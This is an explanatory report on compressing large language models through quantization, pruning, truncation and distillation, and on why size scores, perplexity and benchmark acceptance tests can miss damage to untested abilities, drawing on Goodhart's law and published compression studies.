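# Compressed AI models: when size and complexity scores part from true behaviour

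## How AI models are compressed and how the result is usually scored

Model compression turns a trained AI model into a smaller, faster or simpler one that is supposed to do the same job. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called weights (or parameters), most of them arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices. Training sets the weights. Each time the trained model produces a token, which is a word or a piece of one, the computer has to fetch a large share of the weights from memory and multiply with them. A larger model therefore takes more time and electricity to run, costs more, and may not fit on a laptop. Some researchers compress models instead because a simpler model may be easier to understand.

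In this report, the original model is the model before compression, and a build is any one compressed version of it, with its own method, settings and file. Developers want a build to have a low complexity score, meaning any number for how large or complex a model is, and to behave like the original. The complexity score is easy to measure. Behaviour covers every possible input, so in practice developers run a handful of acceptance tests, which are checks a build must pass before release, and assume the build behaves like the original on untested inputs.

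### What each method throws away

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a group of neighbouring weights (128 is common), picks a scale that spreads the 16 levels across the group's range, and rounds each weight to the closest level, permanently losing the difference. One unusually large weight widens the spacing between levels for its whole group, which may cause many small weights to be rounded to zero. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounding or the scaling to keep each layer's output on a sample of text close to the original. Some schemes also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs.

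Pruning deletes weights. The least restricted form zeroes individual weights wherever they seem to matter least. A 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which lets some chips run the model faster, but the pruner must sometimes delete a weight it would otherwise have kept. Pruning can also remove whole neurons, which makes the network narrower, or whole layers, each of which is a step of the computation.

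Low-rank truncation works on a whole matrix. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns as a sum of simple components ordered by size, and truncation keeps the largest *r* of them. These fit into two thin matrices that together hold *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers, compared with *mn* in the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, *r* = 1,024 halves the count. The discarded components contribute least to the matrix, but plain truncation doesn't account for which inputs the model will receive. If an input lies along a discarded component, the output loses that component's entire contribution.

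Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The student picks up the teacher's behaviour only on the text that the trainers run through both, and may miss some of it even there. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, October 2026) describes how the chip maker distilled the smaller of these two models. At each position, the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely next tokens and a single total for all other tokens, so the training signal did not include how the teacher divided that total. NVIDIA's student also started from its own earlier weights and learned from a larger sibling, so it is debatable which model is the "original". *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, counts distillation as compression only where the student derives directly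 from the teacher, typically by pruning the teacher and then training what is left to imitate it.

Many of these methods need calibration data, a sample of text that the compressor uses to determine what to preserve. The compressor does not account for abilities that the sample never exercises. The sample can be small. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) calibrated two quantization and two pruning methods on about 65,000 tokens of Wikipedia text (128 windows of 512 tokens from WikiText-2).

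### A target and a check

All of this amounts to a constrained problem. Write *p* for the original model, *q* for a candidate build, *C* for the complexity score and *L* for a loss measured on some test data *D*. The compressor then has to solve

$$\min_{q}\; C(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_D(q) \le L_D(p) + \varepsilon ,$$

where ε is the tolerance, the amount of extra loss that the developer is prepared to accept.

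The compressor minimises *C* while keeping the loss on *D* below a set limit. If the loss is under that limit, the compressor can let it rise in order to make the build smaller. Neither *C* nor the loss covers inputs that *D* does not represent, or features of behaviour on *D* that *L* ignores. Suppose *L* is the model's error in predicting Wikipedia text. The loss then doesn't measure skill at writing Python. It also doesn't measure how the build divides its probability among the words that did not come next, because this kind of error depends only on the probability given to the word that did. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people optimise against it, is likely to apply here.

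Developers often reverse the problem by fixing the size and minimising the loss. NVIDIA, for instance, gave an automatic search a budget of 4.8 bits per weight and let it choose which parts of the model got more precision. This approach is an improvement because it optimises the loss directly, but the optimisation still depends only on *D* and *L*.

### Complexity scores and how they disagree

The oldest complexity score is the number of parameters. For pruned models, another score is sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. For truncated models, it is rank, the number of components that remain. For quantized models, the usual score is bits per weight. Operations (often "FLOPs") are the multiplications and additions needed for one pass through the model. The most general score is description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down in an agreed code.

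Even the stated number of bits per weight can understate a model's size. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. But rounded weights are stored in groups, and each group needs a scale. If a group of 128 weights has a 16-bit scale, the scale adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 4.125 bits per weight, or 4.125 gigabytes. Smaller groups add more bits per weight. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, attaches an 8-bit scale to every 16 values and so takes 4.5 bits per value. NVIDIA also keeps some parts of Nemotron 3.5 Super at higher precision, so its candidate builds averaged 4.8 to 4.9 bits per weight. In *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), which describes running a very large model on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, a block of about 35.4 million nominally 3-bit weights occupies 15.5 megabytes, which works out at 3.5 bits per weight.

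Between methods the scores diverge much further. The table applies four of them to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Version of the matrix | Weights kept | Stored size | Multiplications per token | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original at 16 bits | 16.8 million | 33.6 MB | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 bits, a 16-bit scale per 128 weights | 16.8 million | 8.7 MB | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
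| Half the weights pruned, with a one-bit map of the gaps | 8.4 million | 18.9 MB | 8.4 million, if the chip can skip zeros | 4,096 |
| Truncated to rank 1,024 | 8.4 million | 16.8 MB | 8.4 million | 1,024 |

The quantized matrix keeps as many weights as the original, more than either of the other two matrices, but it takes up the least storage. The next smallest takes up nearly twice as much.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that parameter count, operation count and speed can rank the same models in opposite orders. In one family of image models, the version that divides pictures into 8-pixel patches has 86.5 million parameters, performs 78.54 billion operations per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds. The version with 64-pixel patches has more parameters, 95.3 million, but performs only 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds, about 65 times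 faster. Operation counts can also be misleading about the speed of compressed models. Factorising weight matrices can cut operations by 75% and still slow a model down on a graphics chip, because these chips run one large multiplication faster than several small ones. Scattered zeros save far less time than the operation count suggests, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than multiplying them. *The Framework Tax* (2023) gives a similar warning about language models. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that most of these measures move together among variants of one architecture, so the problem is worst in comparisons across different kinds of model or method, where people most want a single number.

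Description length, one measure of a model's complexity, depends on the code used to store the model. The procedure in *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) ends with Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. This step saved 20% to 30% of the storage without changing any weights, so the model's behaviour stayed the same. Pruning could shorten the description by a similar amount and change behaviour a great deal, so description length alone does not show whether behaviour has changed.

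### The usual acceptance tests

For language models the standard check is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Take a text of *T* tokens, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Because perplexity is an average, damage concentrated at a few positions barely changes it. Suppose a compressed model gives the right token half its original probability at one position in every hundred and matches the original everywhere else. Its perplexity rises by a factor of 2^0.01, or 0.7%, so it passes any test that allows a 1% increase. The loss matters more if those positions hold the digits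 in a dosage than if they hold stray adjectives.

The other standard check is benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. According to von Rad and colleagues, much of the compression literature relies on perplexity on WikiText and on benchmarks of factual knowledge and single-step reasoning, such as the multiple-choice exams MMLU and ARC. A typical acceptance test requires the compressed model to keep its perplexity within a set factor of the original's, or to retain some percentage, say 99%, of the original's accuracy.

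Von Rad and colleagues average recovery by taking the mean of the ratios between the build's scores and the original's. NVIDIA takes the median, which can hide large losses. One 4.8-bit candidate for Nemotron 3.5 Super had a median recovery of 100.00% over 13 scores, yet on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam, it scored 73.82 against the original's 76.92, a relative loss of about 4%. Chance is unlikely to explain this loss, because all nine candidates in NVIDIA's comparison scored lower on MMLU-ProX than the 16-bit model, as did every candidate in an earlier round that used a different 16-bit baseline. Readers can see the loss in the individual scores NVIDIA published, but not in the median.

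### How "no loss of accuracy" became the standard claim

The claim goes back to 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla wrote in *Optimal Brain Damage* that one could delete half the weights of a reasonable network and get one that works "just as well, or better". They proposed deleting the weights whose removal would least increase the training error, as estimated from second derivatives. They removed 60% of the roughly 2,600 parameters in a network that read handwritten digits, retrained it, and found that its error on training and test data hardly changed. They cared less about saving memory than about generalising from limited data, which they thought smaller networks would do better, and they described the aim as a trade between training error and complexity. When they cut a whole layer from a larger digit network, its squared error on the training set grew tenfold but it misread a smaller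 share of test digits, so the network got worse by one reasonable measure and better by another. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that this method and simpler ones often removed the wrong weights, though they too judged by error on the training data. By 2015 the motive had changed to fitting networks into phone apps, and Han and colleagues shrank AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, from 240 megabytes to 6.9 "without loss of accuracy". In their tests, its error rate on the ImageNet picture collection was 42.78% both before and after. This shows that the two networks made about the same number of mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they made the same mistakes.

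### Compression in 2026

Developers of large models now build compression into training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a fairly typical method, quantization-aware training. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The experts take up most of the memory. In the later stages of training, the software rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits on every pass but applies the corrections to a precise 32-bit master copy, so the model learns to work with rounded weights.

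NVIDIA repairs the damage from compression with further training. It trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on a trillion tokens of distillation from a larger model in the same family, taught it to follow instructions and use tools, and rounded the result to NVFP4, a 4-bit format. It then trained the 4-bit version to match the next-token probabilities of the 16-bit version. This last stage took about 1,024 GPU-hours per 100 training steps, compared with roughly 27 GPU-hours to make a rounded candidate. The released model has a median recovery of 99.62% over 36 benchmarks.

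Developers can also train a model mostly at low precision from the start. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that NVIDIA pretrained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, keeping the last 15% of the network and several sensitive parts, including the attention projections and the embeddings, at higher precision. No 16-bit version of the pretrained model exists to compare it with. Instead, at three points in the run, NVIDIA branched off a copy, switched it to 16 bits, trained it on another 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The gap stayed below 0.4% on average. This is decent evidence that the training was healthy, but each branch inherited the effects of the earlier 4-bit training, so the comparison cannot show what a model trained at 16 bits throughout would have learned.

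NVIDIA did train matched pairs of smaller models, with one model in each pair trained in 4-bit precision and the other in higher precision. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a loss gap of under 1% between them. Despite their nearly equal losses, the two models in one pair learned in measurably different ways. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, in a pair trained on a trillion tokens each, the 4-bit model had roughly three times as many weight gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) equal to exactly zero.

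NVIDIA's engineers found a clearer case of the same problem when they tried different precisions in different parts of Nemotron 3.5 Super. The output layer turns the model's final internal state into scores for each possible next token. Rounding this layer to 4 bits did not change benchmark accuracy, but it disturbed the narrow margin between stopping and continuing, which governs answer length. The engineers noticed because they counted the tokens in each answer as well as grading it, and they kept the output layer at 8 bits.

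## Why optimising size can damage what nobody measured

A weight that has little effect on the model's performance on the calibration text may matter a great deal for other tasks. A compressor can then remove it with almost no increase in measured error and still do serious damage.

### The cost of removing one weight

Training ends near a point where small changes to a weight barely alter the loss, because the slope of the loss there is close to zero. What remains is curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. If the curvature is *h*, then deleting a weight of size *w* raises the loss by roughly

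$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^2 .$$

Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this estimate to choose which weights to delete from their digit reader. But *h* depends on the data as well as the weight. For example, two weights, A and B, both of size 1, might have curvatures of 10 and 0.01 on the calibration text. On a behaviour that nobody tests, such as following a written procedure without inventing steps, A's curvature might be 0.01 and B's 10.

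| Weight removed | Extra loss on the calibration text | Extra loss on the untested behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.005 | 5 |

A compressor that must remove one of the two weights removes B. The developer sees the loss rise by 0.005, while the loss on the untested behaviour rises by 5. If the calibration data had covered both behaviours equally, removing either weight would have raised the average loss by about 2.5, and the compressor would have reduced the model's size elsewhere.

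The estimate is crude because it treats each weight separately and holds only for small changes, and deleting a weight is often a large change. It also assumes a slope of zero, which training achieves at best for the average over all its data. The slope may be quite steep for one particular kind of input.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, worked out what follows when slope and curvature differ between groups of people in the data. Write θ for the original weights and θ̄ for the pruned ones. The extra loss *R*(*a*) that pruning causes for group *a* then satisfies

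$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_a\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2 + O\!\left(\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^3\right).$$

Here *g*ₐ is the gradient (the slopes for all the weights on that group's data), and λₐ is the greatest curvature in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). The distance between θ̄ and θ is the same for every group, so any difference in the bound comes from *g*ₐ and λₐ.

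Small groups tend to have larger gradients because the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, cancel out at the end of training. With 900 examples of one group and 100 of another, the small group's gradient must be nine times as long. Curvature tends to be higher for groups on which the model's predictions are uncertain. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives "yes" a probability of *f*, the bound on curvature includes the factor *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.25 when *f* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *f* is 0.99.

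Tran and colleagues pruned a network that sorts photographs of faces by ethnicity, removing the smallest weights first. Accuracy on the largest group, labelled White and making up 42% of the photographs, held steady and rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy on the smallest group, labelled Others and making up 7%, started lower and fell drastically. An overall average would understate the damage to the smallest group because it gives the largest group six times as much weight.

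The inequality gives only an upper bound on the harm to a group, though, so a group with a high bound may not be harmed. In one of the paper's experiments, which used a small network and grouped people by age, heavier pruning narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Without any correction, the gap was 17.9 points after 30% pruning and 13.4 points after 90%. Retraining the heavily pruned network so that every group had a similar loss cut the gap to 5 points but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. This correction works only for groups that someone has labelled.

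### Spending a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about attributes that an objective leaves out. In its model, a designer cares about many attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of them. The objective is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes. Resources are limited, more of any attribute uses more of them, and each attribute has a minimum possible value. Theorem 1 states that if the robot's optimisation converges to some state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its minimum in that state.

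The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the robot had reached the optimum with an unmentioned attribute still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective does mention. This would raise the objective, so the robot could not have been at the optimum.

For a compressed model, the attributes are abilities, the resource is the number of bits, and the objective covers only the tested abilities. Suppose half the weights serve a tested ability, the other half serve an untested one, and the budget averages 4 bits per weight. Each extra bit per weight halves the spacing between rounding levels, which divides the squared rounding error by about four. Giving the tested half 6 bits per weight and the untested half 2 keeps the file the same size, but makes the squared error about 16 times smaller in the tested half and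 about 16 times larger in the untested half. Each further bit moved improves the measured score, so an optimiser that uses only that score keeps moving bits until the untested half has none left.

When a developer fixes the tolerated loss and minimises size, the smallest build that passes cannot contain bits used only by an untested ability, because deleting them would shrink the file without changing the measured loss.

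It isn't always bad for an unmentioned attribute to reach its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". The developer of a medical assistant, for example, may be happy to give up its knowledge of football results. Theorem 2 gives conditions that guarantee harm. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must have a floor low enough to be seriously damaging. Optimisation then eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level. In their example, a recommender system that optimises advertising revenue and quality of engagement raises overall value at first, but the value then levels off and falls because the gains come at the expense of diverse content and community well-being.

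A language model can get only so bad at a task. In arithmetic, the limit is roughly the point where the digits it produces are useless. How much that matters depends on who relies on them.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

The theorem describes an optimiser that continues as far as possible. Real developers make a few dozen builds and pick one, and a score can mislead them in more than one way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

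Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, picking the highest score also tends to pick a favourable error. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good builds and scores each on a benchmark of 1,600 questions, with independent errors. At 80% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring build appears, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is. The gap is 1.2 points with 5 builds and 2.5 points with 100.

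The developer loses nothing by choosing that build, since all 20 are equal, but the acceptance test becomes much weaker. If the test tolerates a drop of 1 point and every build is really 2 points worse than the original, whose score is known exactly, a single build passes about 16% of the time. At least one of the 20 passes about 97% of the time.

In practice the errors are correlated, because builds of the same original model answer the same questions and get many of the same ones wrong. A correlation of 0.75 halves the expected inflation in the chosen build's score, to about 0.9 points. Scoring that build again on fresh questions removes the bias.

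Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In compression, the most likely example is very low bit widths. Suppose a group of weights spans −1 to 1 and a typical weight has a size of about 0.3. At 4 bits, the 16 levels are 0.13 apart and a typical rounding error is about 0.04. At 2 bits, the four levels are 0.67 apart and a typical error is about 0.19, nearly two-thirds the size of a typical weight. The approximation ½*hw*² and similar ones assume small changes, so results at 8, 6 and 4 bits are a poor guide to results at 2 bits. A build may well collapse there, at least without further training to repair it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart in general involves a sharp change and is therefore harder to anticipate than the regressional form.

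Simple rounding of both weights and activations to 8 bits failed on older language models once they reached about 6.7 billion parameters, because a few activations became very large and stretched the rounding scale. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on six models in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*. Only the oldest, OPT 6.7B, suffered from the extreme activations, while Command-R, with 35 billion parameters, lost almost no performance. The failure, which many had attributed to size, came from how the earlier models were trained, so it was a poor guide to later ones.

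Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. The equivalent in compression is tuning a compressed model to text that resembles the test.

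Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims, who knows which tests a build must pass and can make the build pass them but behave badly elsewhere.

### How much the calibration text matters

The clearest case of the causal form comes from Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They applied two quantization and two pruning methods to nine models. For each combination, they varied only the calibration data, drawing ten samples from each of five sources. They tested the resulting 1,800 builds on ten tasks and on WikiText perplexity. The table gives some of their results for SparseGPT, a pruning method that here removed half the weights, with calibration text from either C4 (general web pages) or Wikipedia. Accuracy is the mean over the ten tasks.

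| Model | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Accuracy, C4 | Accuracy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11.06 | 9.96 | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA-33B | 7.21 | 6.75 | 63.7% | 61.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.39 | 11.28 | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| OPT-6.7B | 14.25 | 14.46 | 52.9% | 51.2% |

Calibrating LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia, the source of WikiText, improved its WikiText perplexity by a tenth but made it worse at the tasks, so a developer who chose the calibration text by perplexity would have chosen the worse version. The same reversal appears in all six LLaMA and Vicuna models but not in the three OPT models, where calibrating on Wikipedia made both measures worse.

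Stable perplexity didn't guarantee stable behaviour either. When Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna-7B using ten different samples of news articles, its perplexity stayed close to 12.7 (standard deviation 0.18), but its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

Paglieri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They quantized their models using ordinary training text for calibration, then using strings of random punctuation. OPT 6.7B got markedly worse with the punctuation, but the newer models performed about as well as before. Calibration text in other languages and alphabets gave similar results. They also deliberately attempted causal Goodhart by calibrating on the full test sets of two benchmarks, questions and answers included, but found no statistically significant gain on those benchmarks. *DuQuant* (2024), which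 presents another quantization method, also reports that the choice of calibration dataset had a relatively minor effect on LLaMA2-7B.

Much of the disagreement goes away once pruning and quantization are separated. Williams and Aletras found the large effects in pruning, which Paglieri and colleagues did not test. Across all 50 calibration samples, the mean accuracy of a model pruned with SparseGPT varied by 2.4 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. It varied by 0.9 to 1.6 points for 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, and by 0.6 to 1.0 for SpQR, which keeps unusual weights at higher precision. The source of the calibration data hardly mattered for quantization. LLaMA-7B quantized with GPTQ averaged between 63.1% and 63.3% with each of the five sources.

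Paglieri and colleagues also object that most of the variation in the earlier study falls within two standard deviations, which puts its significance in doubt. This is a fair criticism of the quantization results, but it does not invalidate the pruning results. For LLaMA-7B, the averages for C4 and Wikipedia differ by 1.9 points. Each average covers ten builds, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. The difference is roughly nine times its standard error.

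The reassuring result for quantization comes only from English tests. Paglieri and colleagues measured perplexity and three benchmarks of reasoning and common sense. They showed that calibrating on Mandarin text does little harm to a model's English, but they did not check whether calibrating on English text harms its Mandarin, which is closer to what developers actually do. Neither study tested a mixture of experts, the design that DeepSeek uses. In that design, calibration text that never activates an expert provides no information about how that expert behaves in use.

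### Where the analogy with a greedy optimiser breaks down

Compression clearly doesn't destroy every untested ability, as it would if it behaved exactly as Theorem 1 describes. If it did, Paglieri and colleagues could hardly have calibrated successfully on punctuation. At least three of the theorem's features fit compression badly.

One assumption is that every attribute uses its own resources, but abilities in a neural network share weights. If the weights that parse an English sentence also serve an untested legal question, the compressor saves nothing by sacrificing the legal question alone. In the example of weights A and B, the damage came entirely from the reversed curvatures. Had A mattered most for both behaviours, removing B would have caused damage of 0.005 to each. Testing one ability therefore protects others to the extent that they share its weights. It gives the least protection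 to abilities that use their own weights, which may include rare facts.

The objective is also different. Many compressors never look at a task score. As Williams and Aletras explain, the usual methods work through the model layer by layer and choose compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

$$\|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2 ,$$

where *W* holds the layer's original weights and *X* holds the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads the calibration text. This asks the layer to reproduce its whole output, including parts that no benchmark uses. A compressor with this objective can't improve its result by giving up the legal question in favour of the exam questions, as long as both send similar inputs through the layer.

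The protection depends on *X*. If the calibration text never produces inputs in some direction, an error in that direction adds nothing to the sum, so nothing limits how large the compressor can make it. This may be why newer models tolerate strange calibration text. Paglieri and colleagues found that activation patterns in those models are similar across languages, while OPT's vary. If all text produces inputs in roughly the same directions, almost any text will protect them.

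The theorem also lets its robot move any distance from where it started, whereas a compressor usually begins with the original's weights and stays near them. Rounding to the nearest level, for example, moves a weight by at most half the spacing between levels. The inequality of Tran and colleagues shows that the possible extra loss shrinks with the distance ‖θ̄ − θ‖, so staying close gives a rough guarantee for every behaviour, tested or not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal version of this restriction, in which the robot must hold every attribute its objective omits at its starting value. They show that if the objective agrees with the designer's utility whenever those attributes stay fixed, any gain on the objective is also a gain in utility.

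A compressor's anchor is weaker than this because it keeps weights near their original values, which protects abilities only indirectly. A small change can still do serious damage where the gradient or curvature is high. The anchor also weakens as compression gets heavier. Pruning sets each deleted weight to zero. When Williams and Aletras pruned half of LLaMA-7B's weights, its score on the tasks fell from 64.3% to between 52% and 54%, compared with about 63.2% after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ. Distilling into a new, smaller network anchors only the outputs the student learns to match, not the weights.

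So the theorem's strongest conclusion, that untested abilities end up at their floor, does not carry over to compression, but its exchange argument still applies in a narrower form. When an untested ability has its own weights, and neither the calibration data nor the goal of staying close to the original model protects them, the compressor does better on its objective by taking bits from them.

### When choosing a higher score makes things worse

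A flawed score may still be worth following. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked when it no longer is. They write the score as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. For a compressed model, *G* would be how well it does everything its users need, and ξ would be the amount by which the test score overstates this.

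*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three outcomes by what happens to quality, *G*, as the score required for selection rises. In the benign case, the score stops correlating with quality among the top candidates, but quality keeps rising towards its maximum. Under weak Goodhart, quality levels off below its maximum. Under strong Goodhart, it falls to its minimum, so stricter selection makes the result worse.

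Which case applies depends largely on how often the discrepancy is extreme. If quality and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, extreme values are very rare and the outcome is benign. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, about 81% of a build's apparent advantage is real on average. A developer should discount the scores but still choose the build with the highest score.

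Heavy-tailed discrepancies, where large errors are uncommon but not negligible, give a much worse picture. For these El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the candidates than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1},$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.9 this means taking no fewer than about half the candidates, and at 0.99 no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely needs a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, picking the best of 20 builds, which is the top 5%, needs a correlation of nearly 0.999. Few benchmarks are likely to track overall quality that closely.

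These figures assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which may well be false in compression. Moving bits from untested abilities to tested ones inflates a build's score and lowers its overall quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when both quantities are normal and quality varies more than the discrepancy, this kind of dependence changes the size of the effect but the outcome stays benign. They also construct an example in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and large discrepancies go with low quality. In that example, selecting for the score drives quality down to its minimum, and the fall is faster when the tail is lighter.

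Both papers work with thresholds that rise without limit, while a benchmark stops at 100% and a developer has a finite number of builds. Neither paper measured the discrepancy for compressed models, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications. The calibration experiments are suggestive. With 4-bit GPTQ on LLaMA-7B, choosing the calibration source with the best perplexity did not change average task accuracy. With SparseGPT, the same choice gave accuracy 2 points lower than the best source for accuracy did. Mild quantization that stays close to the original probably falls in the benign or weak range for most behaviour, while heavy pruning can already be past the point where a better score means a worse model.

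## The case that benchmark scores are enough

On this view, carefully rounding a model's weights to 8 bits, or often to 4, reduces its accuracy on a broad set of benchmarks so little that further tests would not change a developer's decision to release it. This is reasonable because careful rounding keeps the weights close to their original values, and many abilities share weights. If the model loses very little accuracy on exams, coding problems and long documents, it probably loses very little on similar untested tasks too.

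Testing also costs money. Three model sizes in three formats make nine builds to test, and every new rounding method adds more. *ACE-Compression* (2026), one of the broader test suites, covers over 25,000 questions and 1,785 role-playing dialogues. If a build loses 1% of its accuracy and costs a fifth as much to run, more testing would have to find serious damage to justify its cost. This part of the argument is a judgement, since none of the studies below estimates the cost of the failures that extra tests would catch.

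### Three sizes and three formats

The best evidence for this view is *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), which reports over 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama-3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It compares the 16-bit originals with compressed versions in three formats. FP8 stores weights and activations as 8-bit floating-point numbers, INT8 stores both as 8-bit integers, and INT4 stores weights as 4-bit integers but keeps activations at 16 bits. The team tuned its methods on an older set of academic benchmarks (Leaderboard V1) and checked the results on a harder one (V2), which guards against tuning to the test. The table gives each compressed version's score as a percentage of the original's. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to grade answers to 500 difficult prompts, HumanEval+ tests programming, and RULER tests the use of documents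 up to 128,000 tokens long.

| Model and format | V1 | V2 | Arena-Hard | HumanEval+ | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, FP8 | 99.3 | 101.2 | 103.9 | 101.0 | 100.0 |
| 8B, INT8 | 100.3 | 101.5 | 105.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| 8B, INT4 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| 70B, FP8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 101.2 | 100.3 | 99.6 |
| 70B, INT8 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| 70B, INT4 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
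| 405B, FP8 | 100.1 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 101.1 | too costly |
| 405B, INT8 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 100.4 | too costly |
| 405B, INT4 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.5 | too costly |

Some FP8 figures are above 100 and some are below, as expected if the differences were only noise. The INT4 builds never score higher than the original, so their loss is probably real, but it is usually between 1% and 3%. The worst figure, 93.0 on Arena-Hard, is still within the overlap of the 95% confidence intervals. In return, the 4-bit version of the largest model runs on 4 chips instead of 16 and cuts the cost of each query by a factor of five to seven.

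Kurtić and colleagues also compared the models' answers directly, having each model always choose its most likely next word. Compared with the original models' answers, those of the larger compressed models scored 0.7 out of 1 for shared words and 0.96 on an automatic measure of shared meaning. On this view, an answer that makes the same point in other words is as good as the original.

All five authors work at Red Hat AI, whose parent company publishes quantized models, so they have an interest in favourable results for quantization. One of them, Dan Alistarh, also co-invented GPTQ, the 4-bit method that they found better than its rival AWQ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support. It found that a median of 4.8% of test items changed between right and wrong in Red Hat's builds, compared with 13.7% in hobbyists' builds of 2023-era models.

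The comparison of GPTQ and AWQ also shows why the benchmarks have to be broad. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AWQ had a slightly higher academic average than GPTQ (50.05 to 49.82), so a developer who used only that score would have chosen AWQ. But AWQ was 2.9 points behind on open-ended tasks, and on the programming test HumanEval it scored 63.0, while GPTQ scored 67.1 and the original model 67.3.

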